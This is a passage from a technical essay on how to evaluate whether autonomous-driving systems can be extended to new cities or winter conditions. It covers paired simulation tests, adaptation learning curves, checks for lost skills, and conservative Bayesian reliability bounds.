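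That zero is easy to overinterpret. For both the blocked road and the wall, the ordinary route is an empty road, so the alteration adds an obstacle and also requires the car to wait, which CARLA's training scenarios didn't show. A harmonic mean of 0 implies that no run succeeded, including those at the wall without a picture of a road, so the photograph can't fully explain the failures. To isolate the photograph's effect, an evaluator would have to compare a plain wall with a printed one, using a model that can stop at the plain wall. The result also comes from just five routes. With 17 classes and 100 pairs, each class has about six pairs on average, enough to expose a failure but not to estimate how often it occurs.

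### The rule-based expert

The expert in the last row of the table lost only 1.8% of its success rate, but this does not show that hand-written rules generalize better than learned models, because the comparison is unfair. The expert receives exact data from the simulator, so it never has to recognise a hay bale in an image. The researchers also extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, whereas the benchmark forbids developers from training their models on those scenarios.

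PlanT 2.0 helps separate the two advantages because, like the expert, it receives exact positions, but it learned its behaviour from ordinary scenarios. It lost more than any other model, which suggests that most of the expert's advantage came from its rules for these scenarios, although PlanT 2.0 also differs from the expert in other ways.

The expert is mainly there to show that the routes are solvable, but it isn't fully reliable even for this. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine partly in the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, but HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36. An evaluator who relied on the expert would have wrongly rejected the test as unsolvable.

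### Changing one factor in steps

A pair shows that a change matters, but not how large it has to be. Bulat and colleagues extended the method by varying one measured factor in steps. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows from 3.64 metres to nothing over 12 steps. They counted gaps of at least 2.30 metres as passable, allowing for mirrors and a safety margin. For each width, they recorded how often a system tried to pass and how often it passed without contact.

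TFv6, a recent model, tried to pass in most runs only when the gap was wider than about 2.82 metres, and it usually passed cleanly above 2.84 metres. It therefore rarely attempted gaps it couldn't get through, although it also did not attempt some that were wide enough. BridgeDrive tried to pass at every width, even when the cars blocked the road completely, and pushed one of them up to 55 metres.

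The driving score doesn't reliably distinguish these two behaviours. A car that stops at a blockage after 40% of its route scores 40, while one that hits a parked car and drives on to the end scores 60. In the blocked gaps, SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages the share of passable situations that the system passes cleanly and the share of blocked ones where it stops. A system that always stops scores 0.5. Across the gap test and two tests of turning left through oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although their driving scores were close, at 75.5 and 71.8.

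TFv6's success in one kind of situation did not carry over to another. It stopped in all 12 runs where the gap between parked cars was blocked, but it waited in only 6 of 29 cases where the gaps in oncoming traffic were too short for a left turn.

The taxi operator could vary a condition in steps to decide where to set the limits of its ODD. If the taxi starts scraping snowbanks when they leave less than 2.9 metres of free road, the operator can limit the ODD to streets with at least that much free width plus a margin. Reducing the simulated grip of the tyres in steps would likewise show how little grip makes the taxi's usual following distance too short, if the simulator models braking accurately.

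These tests also show how much chance can affect a single pair. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. An evaluator who ran each route of a pair only once might mistake such a difference for the effect of the change.

A paired test can also keep the road fixed and change the system. SimLingo normally generates text about the scene before it chooses a path. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang et al., 2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on the Bench2Drive routes with and without this text. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the others. The same design can test retention by running the taxi's software on the old dry routes before and after it is trained on snow.

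### Two new towns, two levels of difficulty

A simulated town can also serve as the new condition, though it is a much larger change than one snowbank. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained driving agents in two of CARLA's towns and tested them in two others without further training. They trained each version of the agent five times and ran 60 trials per town with each trained copy. Their best version reached its destination in 36.6% of trials in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04. The 95% confidence intervals, 30.5–42.7% and 84.0–87.2%, are far apart.

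The three main comparison agents also did much worse in Town03 than in Town04. They succeeded in 29.5%, 28.3% and 5.3% of trials in Town03, and in 80.0%, 82.5% and 33.4% in Town04. New towns therefore vary in difficulty, and a developer that had tested only in Town04 would have badly overestimated how its agent would do in Town03.

Success rates also varied widely between routes in the same town. The best agent's ranged from 23% to 69% on the routes in Town03 and from 40% to 100% on the routes in Town04. One comparison agent succeeded in 98% and 74% of trials on two Town03 routes and never on the other four. With only six test routes in each town, a different selection could have produced very different averages. The confidence intervals don't reflect this, because they cover only the variation between training runs.

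The agents drove alone, at noon in clear weather, so the study left out most of what makes city driving hard, and its results mainly concern road layout. The agents also received no directions, so at some junctions they could not know which way the test required them to go. A real taxi with a navigation system wouldn't have this problem. Khanzada and Kwon trained no agent in Town03 or Town04, so the low score in Town03 may be partly because that town is hard for any agent. The study gives the taxi operator reason to choose test routes from all over the second city, and not to treat success there as evidence about a third.

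### What a simulator leaves out

Fail2Drive limits its claims to simulation. It argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary seems too strong for a system trained on real camera images, which might fail in CARLA simply because the graphics look artificial. Pairing removes part of this problem, since both runs have the same graphics, but it doesn't help if the altered object is itself unrealistic. A simulated snowbank might be a smooth white shape that is much easier or much harder to detect than a real heap of grey slush.

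The behavior of other drivers is another weakness of simulation. In many scenarios they follow scripts, and adding snow doesn't change a script written for dry streets. Real drivers in snow slow down, leave longer gaps and sometimes slide through a junction. If the simulated drivers do none of this, the evaluator is testing the taxi in snow with summer traffic. The operator could record how people drive in the first city's winter and adjust the scripts to match, without needing any automated driving in snow.

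Scenarios can also have faults that go unnoticed. Bulat and colleagues selected 23 roadside objects for one test. Two failed the initial checks, and seven others passed them but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In another scenario, the oncoming cars were so close together that they crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. The team found these faults by inspecting the running simulation and the recordings. Without such checks, an evaluator could blame the driving system for a failure caused by a broken scenario.

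### Checking generated scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use generative models, which learn from recorded traffic and produce new situations. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in existing methods, whose scenarios tend to become less realistic the harder the method pushes towards a collision. Its own method starts with a safe scene, finds the road user whose behaviour matters most and changes that behaviour just enough to remove the safety margin. This resembles a paired test, except that a generative model produces the other road users' reactions.

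A generated scenario can look convincing and still be physically unlikely or impossible. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, published a five-part protocol in October 2026 to check for this:

1. Test whether the generator's internal numbers correspond to physical quantities such as speed and position.
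2. Check whether they do so better than a simple statistical summary of the data.
3. Trace how the generator turns these numbers into a manoeuvre.
4. Change the numbers and see whether the manoeuvre changes as intended.
5. Check the resulting motion against the limits of real vehicles.

They demonstrated the protocol on a generator trained on about 44,600 lane-change manoeuvres from German motorways. The last step checks that a vehicle's total acceleration stays within what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, its sideways acceleration within 3 m/s², and its sideways jerk (the rate at which that acceleration changes) within 5 m/s³. Some real drivers also exceed these limits, so the protocol compares the generated manoeuvres with the recorded ones instead of requiring every generated manoeuvre to pass.

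For five of the six types of manoeuvre, the overall pass rates of generated and recorded motion differed by about five percentage points or less. The exception was crossing several lanes to the left in one movement, where the overall rate fell from 84.3% for recorded motion to 74.5% for generated motion, and the share within the jerk limit fell from 98.3% to 76.6%. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the generator was trained on too few examples of this manoeuvre, and that jerk magnifies small errors in the motion. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator, since rare manoeuvres are a main reason for using a generator.

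The fourth step matters most for paired tests. Changing one internal number often altered more than one physical quantity, such as a vehicle's speed at both the start and the end of the manoeuvre, and doubling the change did not double the effect. An evaluator who wants the same lane change at a higher speed may therefore get one that also differs in other ways. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring each generated pair and discarding those in which anything besides the intended quantity has changed, as Bulat and colleagues do with their scenarios.

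A scenario can pass every check in the protocol and still be useless for snow. The protocol's tyre limit assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8, which allows accelerations of up to about 7.8 m/s². If packed snow has a coefficient of 0.25, the limit is about 2.5 m/s², so the protocol would accept a path that requires 3 m/s² sideways even though a car could not follow it. The operator would need to lower the limits, and preferably train the generator on winter traffic. The protocol also doesn't check whether the other drivers react plausibly or how often such a manoeuvre occurs. Results from generated scenarios can therefore show that the taxi fails in a given situation, but not how much that failure adds to its overall risk.

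## Measuring what an extension costs in data and training

If tests in unseen districts or simulated snow show that the system is not ready for the new conditions, the operator needs to know how much work would make it ready and whether the reworked system would still be safe in the old conditions. These are the adaptation and retention claims, which an evaluator can check with four measures. Let E(n) be the share of test scenarios in the new conditions that the system fails after developers train it on n hours of driving from those conditions.

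- The zero-shot level is E(0), the failure rate before any such training.
- The data to threshold is the smallest n at which E(n) is no higher than an agreed limit.
- The final level is the failure rate when the budget runs out or more data stops helping.
- The loss in the old conditions is the adapted system's failure rate there minus the original system's, on the same tests.

Depending on the method, the main expense of an extension may be labelling, computing time, a detailed map or engineers' time, so the evaluator should ask for those figures as well as the hours of driving.

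### Two invented learning curves

Suppose the taxi operator is choosing between two driving systems, A and B, neither of which has trained on snow. It sets the limit at 10 failures per 1,000 deliberately difficult snow scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios per 1,000 each system fails as its training data grows.

| Hours of snow data | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
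| System A | 30 | 24 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| System B | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

A fails half as often as B in the zero-shot test and still fails less often after 40 hours of training data. But from 10 hours on, each doubling of the data removes 15% of A's failures and 30% of B's, so B reaches the limit after about 150 hours and A after about 420. If the operator's test cars can record 400 hours of snow in a winter, B can be ready within one season, but A needs data from a second.

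In practice the operator would have to choose long before the end of the table. After 80 hours it has four measurements for B besides the zero-shot one: 40, 28, 20 and 14 failures per 1,000. They fit a curve on which each doubling of the data removes 30% of the failures. They also roughly fit a curve on which no amount of data can remove the last 10 failures per 1,000, perhaps because the cameras can't detect ice, and each doubling removes 48% of the rest. This second curve gives 41, 26, 18 and 14 at the same points, and it approaches 10 without ever reaching it.

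With 1,000 test scenarios per measurement, chance alone typically shifts a count of 28 by about 5, which is too much noise to distinguish the two curves. At 160 hours the curves predict 9.6 and 12.3 failures per 1,000, and the operator would need about 6,000 test scenarios to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. A forecast made at 80 hours should therefore be a range, from 150 hours to never in this case.

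### Fine-tuning on recordings from the new city

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) measured a curve of this kind for a move from Boston to Singapore. They trained the end-to-end planner SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes and then fine-tuned it on growing shares of the Singapore part. In their open-loop tests, planning error is the plan's average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds, and the collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit a recorded vehicle.

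RoCA, the researchers' own method, adds a library of 7,168 typical situations to the planner, each paired with a path from human driving. For a new scene, it finds the most similar stored situations and estimates a path from the paths paired with them. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also measures how uncertain each estimate is. Developers can use the estimated paths as extra training targets, even for unlabelled recordings, and choose the scenes with the most uncertain estimates for labelling.

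| Share of Singapore data | Ordinary fine-tuning, random scenes | RoCA, most uncertain scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 0.791 m, 0.154% |
| 5% | 0.891 m, 0.198% | 0.673 m, 0.135% |
| 10% | 0.839 m, 0.201% | 0.604 m, 0.113% |
| 15% | 0.823 m, 0.185% | 0.561 m, 0.102% |
| All | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.492 m, 0.096% |

Keeping the collision rate at or below 0.114% takes all the data with ordinary fine-tuning and about a tenth of it with RoCA. Most of this reduction in data comes from the training method rather than the choice of scenes. With 10% of the data, choosing uncertain scenes lowered the collision rate of ordinary fine-tuning from 0.201% to 0.172%, while RoCA reached 0.133% with random scenes.

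The results for ordinary fine-tuning also show that extrapolating from small amounts of data can be badly wrong. Planning error fell by 0.068 metres between 5% and 15% of the data, and was 0.54 metres with all the data. Assuming the same drop for every additional ten percentage points would give a final error of about 0.25 metres, while assuming the same drop each time the data tripled would give about 0.71 metres.

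With small amounts of Singapore data, ordinary fine-tuning brought the plans closer to the human path but left the collision rate higher than before any adaptation. The higher rate may be due to chance, because the validation set has only about 6,000 samples for both cities together, and the difference between 0.174% and 0.198% is one or two samples. Some of the gains from fine-tuning may come from familiar streets, since most places in the nuScenes validation set also appear in its training set.

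Developers can do some of the work before they choose a new city. When Yasarla and colleagues trained another planner, VAD, on Boston data with RoCA's extra targets, its zero-shot collision rate in Singapore was 0.211%. Without those targets, the rate was 0.430%, and ordinary fine-tuning on Singapore data lowered it only to 0.263%.

### Adapting from a map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, avoid local recordings altogether. Their method, NOMAD, works as follows:

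1. A planner learns to imitate human drivers from 3,200 nine-second recordings in Boston.
2. Developers build a simulator of Singapore from its lane-level map, speed limits and traffic density. A program places cars on the lanes and gives each one a destination.
3. Every car in the simulator runs a copy of the planner, which learns by trial and error. It earns 1 point for reaching the destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
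4. A penalty keeps the planner's choices close to those of the original Boston planner, so that it doesn't collect points by driving in a way no person would.

The simulated practice took 72 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips and covered a billion steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 28,000 hours of driving. Wang and colleagues then compared planners in Singapore scenarios by how often the car reached its destination within nine seconds and how closely its driving resembled that of local drivers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

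| Planner | Destinations reached | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston planner, zero-shot | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Planner that imitates 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Human drives, replayed in the simulator's coarse steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's figures are ranges because the balance between the two measures varies with the stage of practice. The improvement depended on the local map, as the planner improved much less in Singapore when it practised on Boston's streets instead. A planner that had both the practice and 3,200 Singapore recordings did only modestly better than NOMAD.

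NOMAD mostly improved the planner's ability to stay on the road. Failures to reach the destination that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of all episodes to 0.9%, and those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The planner received the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so it didn't have to recognise anything in camera images. In the main tests every moving vehicle also ran the same planner, and copies of one planner may interact more smoothly with each other than with Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues name local driving culture and incomplete maps as limits, and present NOMAD as a way to adapt a planner with few resources, not as proof that the planner is ready for the road. The method might help the taxi operator with the second city's narrow streets, but it would do little for snow because the map doesn't include it.

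### Adapting during use

A driving model can also adapt while the car is driving. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes a method that adjusts a small part of the model after each camera frame, without labels. In SparseDrive, it adjusts 7,680 of the 86 million parameters, and each adjustment takes about 18 milliseconds.

The method uses the model's confidence about the objects it detects, along with the distance between the car's actual position and the position the model planned a moment earlier. It keeps an adjustment only if the adjustment would have brought that earlier plan closer to where the car went.

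The researchers tried this with the Boston-trained version of SparseDrive. In Boston, its planning error was 0.61 metres and its collision rate was 0.01%. The arrows show its results in Singapore without and with adaptation.

| District | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51 → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45 → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10 → 0.06% |

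Adaptation closed 10% to 36% of the gap to Boston in planning error and 8% to 46% of the gap in collisions. It closed the least in Holland Village, the hardest district. These figures aren't comparable with those of Yasarla and colleagues, whose Boston-trained SparseDrive had a lower planning error across Singapore than this one had in any of the three districts. The two teams must have trained or scored the model differently.

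The recorded drives also make the task easier than it would be in service, because they let the method compare the model's plan with what a human driver did. In a driverless taxi, the model does the steering, so a close match between the plan and the taxi's route would mostly show that the taxi had followed its plan.

The researchers also ran a closed-loop test on ten CARLA routes, but with heavy image noise rather than a new city. The driving score rose for all five models, but the success rate rose for only two. TCP succeeded on one more route (from 20% to 30%) and SimLingo on two more (from 40% to 60%). Where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation, which favours the method.

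On nuScenes, the method discards its adjustments at the end of each scene. This limits the harm a bad adjustment can do, but these tests therefore can't show what happens when a taxi keeps adapting for a whole shift. Such a taxi would soon be running a slightly different model from the one the evaluator tested.

### Extending the software around a frozen model

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained driving model unchanged and extends the software around it. It adds programmed skills for merging, passing obstacles and obeying signals, a small vision-language model that proposes which skill to use in a scene, and a filter that checks the resulting commands. During a merge, for example, the driving model may steer while a skill controls the speed.

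They built the system in three stages on simulated routes. The first two stages used different versions of Bench2Drive, and the third used Fail2Drive, which pairs ordinary routes with altered ones. At each stage, AI coding agents studied records of the drives and revised the skills and the rules for combining them.

The headline results for Fail2Drive average the ordinary and altered routes, which the benchmark's own comparisons keep separate. Huang and colleagues' supplement gives the success rates for each type of route. They are shown here for each driving model alone and with the third stage of ROSE-Drive.

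| Driving model | Ordinary routes | Altered routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 → 95.0% | 55.0 → 89.0% | 67.2 → 92.0% |
| AutoMoT | 73.0 → 91.0% | 55.0 → 87.0% | 64.0 → 89.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 → 99.0% | 75.0 → 94.0% | 85.0 → 96.5% |

SimLingo's 55.0% on altered routes should therefore be compared with 89.0%, not 92.0%. The gap between ordinary and altered routes shrank from 24.3 to 6.0 points. SimLingo normally uses only a camera, but the surrounding system also gives it information from lidar, so some of the improvement may come from the extra sensor.

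These results also come after adaptation, because Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes to revise and check the third stage. Before that revision, the second stage succeeded on 80.0% of all Fail2Drive routes with SimLingo and 82.0% with AutoMoT. About half of SimLingo's improvement therefore came from skills developed for other routes, and the rest from work on Fail2Drive itself. On the 132 routes kept out of the revision, AutoMoT's success rate rose from 68.9% alone to 94.7% with the third stage. The developers had probably already studied the kinds of alteration on those routes, since the whole benchmark has only 17.

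Longest6, a set of 36 long routes, is a cleaner test because nobody used it for revision. AutoMoT's driving score there was 25 alone and 36, 44 and 52 with the three successive stages. SimLingo's rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47. The improvements do carry over to new routes, but a score of about 50 still means a lot of bad driving. Huang and colleagues give no figures for the engineering time or the agents' computing costs at each stage.

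### Planning quality and safety

The adaptation claim is about risk in the new conditions, but most of these studies measure the quality of the plans. Plan quality is more practical to measure because every recorded frame provides a distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, whereas serious crashes are too rare to count in a few hours of driving.

In open-loop tests the car never carries out its plans, so the collision rates are not crash rates. nuScenes has two labelled moments per second, so if every counted collision were a real crash, a collision rate of 0.1% would mean a crash about every eight minutes.

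An extension can reduce a model's planning error and still raise its collision rate. When Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive on darkened images, its planning error in the dark fell from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. In the study of adaptation during use, a version that relied only on comparing plans with the car's actual motion reduced the planning error of another model, UniAD, but raised its collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the mismatch between offline measures and actual driving among the core problems of training.

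The closed-loop studies come closer to measuring safety, but NOMAD's simulator leaves out perception and most vehicle physics, and CARLA's routes contain far more hazards per kilometre than ordinary roads. An operator can use these results to choose between methods and to estimate how much data it will need, but it has to test the finished version in the second city or in snow to measure the risk there.

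### Fine-tuning for a country, then for a vehicle

A company that expands to many places has to adapt its driving system repeatedly. To limit this repetition, Ullrich and colleagues propose training one general driving model in simulation with an ideal set of sensors, then fine-tuning it in two steps.

The first step adapts the model to a country. Experts in that country rate possible paths in many traffic scenes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and developers then train the driving model to choose paths that the reward model rates highly. Developers therefore don't have to specify exactly how assertively to merge in Italy, for example, or when to give way to a pedestrian who is only looking at the road. Similar countries, such as those of the EU, could share a model.

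The second step adapts the country's model to a vehicle. Developers replace the ideal sensors in the simulation with those of the actual vehicle, adjust the simulated motion to match the vehicle's, and continue training. The model then runs in a real car without controlling it, before closed-loop tests and field trials. A company with one type of vehicle could reverse the two steps.

Five countries and four types of vehicle make 20 combinations. Training each from scratch takes 20 full training runs, while the proposal takes one full run, five fine-tunings for countries and 20 for vehicles. That is 26 jobs instead of 20, so the proposal saves money only if fine-tuning costs much less than full training. Ullrich and colleagues tested none of this, and they leave open how many scenes and ratings a country needs, what its reward model would cost and who would be responsible for it.

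The proposal also has no step for weather. Snow would presumably belong in the general model, because it falls in many countries. The taxi's second city is in the same country as the first, so the taxi could use the same reward model there, but the operator would still have to find out whether the car can handle trams.

### Developers' own figures

Wang and colleagues summarize a 2025 account by the British developer Wayve of what it learned from a tour of 500 cities. They report that a large model can drive without local data in cities similar enough to those it was trained on, but that cities with distinctly different traffic patterns still require recordings of human drivers. They describe collecting such recordings as the usual practice and cite the example of Waymo, which planned in 2025 to start in Tokyo by collecting data with human-driven cars.

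This gives a rough idea of when a developer needs local data, but not how much. "Close enough" has no definition that an evaluator could apply to a new city in advance, and a city that turns out to need more data can always be judged not close enough afterward.

An exact figure would need context too. Suppose a developer announces that its system was ready for a new country after 300 hours of local driving. The evaluator would have to ask:

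- what limit the system had to meet, on which streets, and whether a safety driver was on board
- how well it drove before the 300 hours
- how much data from similar countries it had already learned from, including unlabelled video
- how the developer chose the 300 hours
- how the new version drives in the old country

Some hours of driving data are far more useful for training than others. Xu and colleagues suggest scoring a scenario by adding up how dangerous it is, how uncertain the model is about it and how different it is from the existing training data. A developer that records 10,000 hours and trains on the most useful 300 still has to pay for recording all 10,000. The scores also change as the model learns, so the first 300 hours in a country may improve it much more than the next 300.

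A company may also announce results only from the country where adaptation went best. Results from every country it has tried, including the ones it gave up on, would be much better evidence for predicting how adaptation will go in the next country.

### Testing for lost skills

In NOMAD's reverse test, Wang and colleagues put a planner trained to drive in Singapore in Boston, where it kept to the left. In one scene, it met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. A Boston planner adapted to Singapore could pick up the same habit and still keep left when it returns to Boston. Xu and colleagues list this kind of catastrophic forgetting among the well-known problems of end-to-end training. But the main results of both NOMAD and RoCA cover driving in the new city, so they don't show how much the adapted models forgot.

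Developers have several ways to protect old skills, and each leaves something to test:

- They can mix old recordings into the new training data. This protects the skills that those recordings exercise, and rare ones may still fade.
- They can penalise the model for departing from its old behaviour. NOMAD does this, but it applies the penalty to situations on the new city's streets, so it doesn't directly protect driving in the old city.
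- They can change only a few of the model's internal numbers. When the researchers who studied adaptation during use tried it on normal images, both planning error and collisions fell slightly on average. That shows little harm when the conditions haven't changed. It doesn't show whether a model that has adapted to Singapore can go back to Boston.
- They can freeze the model and add to the software around it, as in ROSE-Drive. The model then forgets nothing, but the new parts may interfere with it.

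Huang and colleagues measured the danger of such interference. The full third-stage system completed 60 of 62 routes from the first version of Bench2Drive without hitting any vehicle. Without the checks on whether the driving model was ready to take back control from a skill, it completed 55 and hit four vehicles. The 60 successes suggest that the system kept its old skills through two rounds of revision, but there is no first-stage result on the same routes from which to calculate any loss.

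To measure how an extension affects performance in the old conditions, an evaluator needs a fixed set of tests from those conditions that developers never use for training. Both the old and new versions drive each scenario several times. For example, a taxi's old version might fail 40 of 5,000 dry and rainy scenarios, and the snow-trained version 42. Although the totals are almost equal, the new version may have fixed 25 old failures and added 27 new ones. If 18 of those 27 happen at wet junctions, the operator has a problem that doesn't show up in the totals.

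Some of the 27 new failures might have appeared without the snow data. Retraining a model can change its behavior even when the data stays the same, so the evaluator should ask the developer to retrain the old model on the old data as a control. If the control also adds about 25 failures, the snow data probably isn't the cause, and the remedy is a more stable training process. In either case, the new version has to pass the old tests, because passengers will ride in that version. If a skill does disappear, a record linking each model version to its training data, as Xu and colleagues recommend, is helpful.

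The comparison should include both the originally approved version and the one just before the extension. Suppose the operator treats a 3% rise in the failure rate on the original streets as harmless each time it extends the service. After five extensions, the taxis could fail 16% more often on those streets, even though each extension passed its test.

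## Counting earlier driving as evidence for the new conditions

Before extending the system to new conditions, the operator has to show that it fails rarely enough there, and ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. The taxi service has a long record from its present streets and would like to count some of it. The easiest way to judge how much it may count is to start from the amount of testing it would need with no record.

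### Testing from nothing

Suppose the system fails in a fraction q of all scenarios, and a failure in one scenario makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that it completes N scenarios without failing is then (1 − q)^N. If q were 1 in 1,000, this chance would be 0.999^N, and for any higher q it would be smaller still. Setting it to 5% gives

0.999^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

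About 3,000 failure-free scenarios therefore support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This means that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. For any other small limit q, the number of failure-free scenarios needed, N, is roughly 3/q, so a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million scenarios.

Nuclear engineers use the same equation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They also list the assumptions that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, attaches to such tests. The test cases must be independent and occur in the same proportions as in service, the testers must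 notice any failure, and the software must pass every test.

Independent tests are hard to get on the road. If the taxi operator cuts 3,000 scenarios from recordings of 30 snowy days, and the system's failures depend mostly on the kind of snow, the operator may have closer to 30 independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds that account for the evaluator's doubts about independence.

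A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also lenient. At that rate, a taxi that meets five scenarios per kilometre would fail every 200 kilometres on average. Deaths are much rarer. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that a system is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Fleets are much larger now, but if earlier driving counts for nothing, each new version and each new city requires the same mileage again.

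### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets the evaluator use existing knowledge, for instance from simulation or from checking the design, which testing from scratch ignores. The evaluator starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of q, and each failure-free scenario shifts probability towards the lower values. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

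Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The evaluator states only a few defensible beliefs, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

Suppose the evaluator is 80% sure that q is at most 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. If that 20% were at 1 in 10 instead, a few dozen tests would reveal the problem. A system that only just misses the limit is much harder to catch. After n failure-free scenarios, the confidence that q is within the limit is at least

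C = 0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% confidence after about 1,730 scenarios instead of 2,995. "Confidence" here means the probability that the system meets the limit, given the stated belief and the tests, so the two numbers are based on slightly different definitions of confidence.

The saving comes entirely from the evaluator's initial 80% confidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an evaluator who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An evaluator who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than the 275 million that the ordinary calculation requires.

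### "No worse than before"

None of this uses the old driving record yet. To use it, the evaluator needs a belief about how the old conditions relate to the new ones.

Safety rules in several industries rely on such a belief. IEC 61508 accepts a "proven in use" argument only if the past experience comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, find this too strict, since a small change usually makes old evidence only a little less relevant. Other rules are looser. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. American regulators simplify approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French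 railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody seemed to have defined these notions mathematically, and proposed defining them as the evaluator's probability that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

That belief alone does not show that the expected failure probability is low. Suppose the old failure probability is known to be 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator is 90% sure that the new one is no higher. The expected failure probability could still be about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the new one is higher, and in that case the system might fail every time.

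Using the old system's failure probabilities as the prior for the new one is also a mistake, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. Littlewood and colleagues show that this makes the result too optimistic. For example, suppose there was an 80% chance that the old system failed in 1 scenario in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it failed in 1 in 100. With that prior, 500 failure-free scenarios give 99.8% confidence that the new system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. But the new system might have improved only in the bad case, from 1 in 100 to 1.1 in 1,000. That is still above the limit, and 500 scenarios would be much less likely to expose it, so the correct confidence would be 87%.

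Salako and colleagues describe several situations that justify believing a system will be "no worse" than before. One is the addition of a safety monitor that works independently of the main system, so that the new system fails unsafely only in cases where the old one would have too. Another is a move from harsher to milder conditions. If the failure rate in each type of situation stays the same, and the types with high failure rates become rarer, the overall failure rate can't rise. Some doubt remains in both cases, because the monitor may have unexpected side effects and the evaluator may be wrong about which situations are hard.

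### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies this approach to a change of TOD. In its example, an automated vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and the evaluator wants to know how far that record supports driving on the same roads with the same software in spring and summer.

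The method has two unknowns: X_old, the probability of failure per scenario in the old conditions, and X_new, the same probability in the new ones. Three constraints limit what the evaluator believes about them:

- P(X_old ≤ ε) = θ: with confidence θ, the old failure probability is at most some very low value ε.
- P(X_new ≤ ε) = θ: the same holds for the new one.
- P(X_new ≤ X_old) = φ: with confidence φ, the new conditions are no worse than the old.

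Each prior that meets the three constraints gives a probability that X_new is at most p after m failure-free scenarios in the old conditions and n in the new. The result is the lowest of these probabilities.

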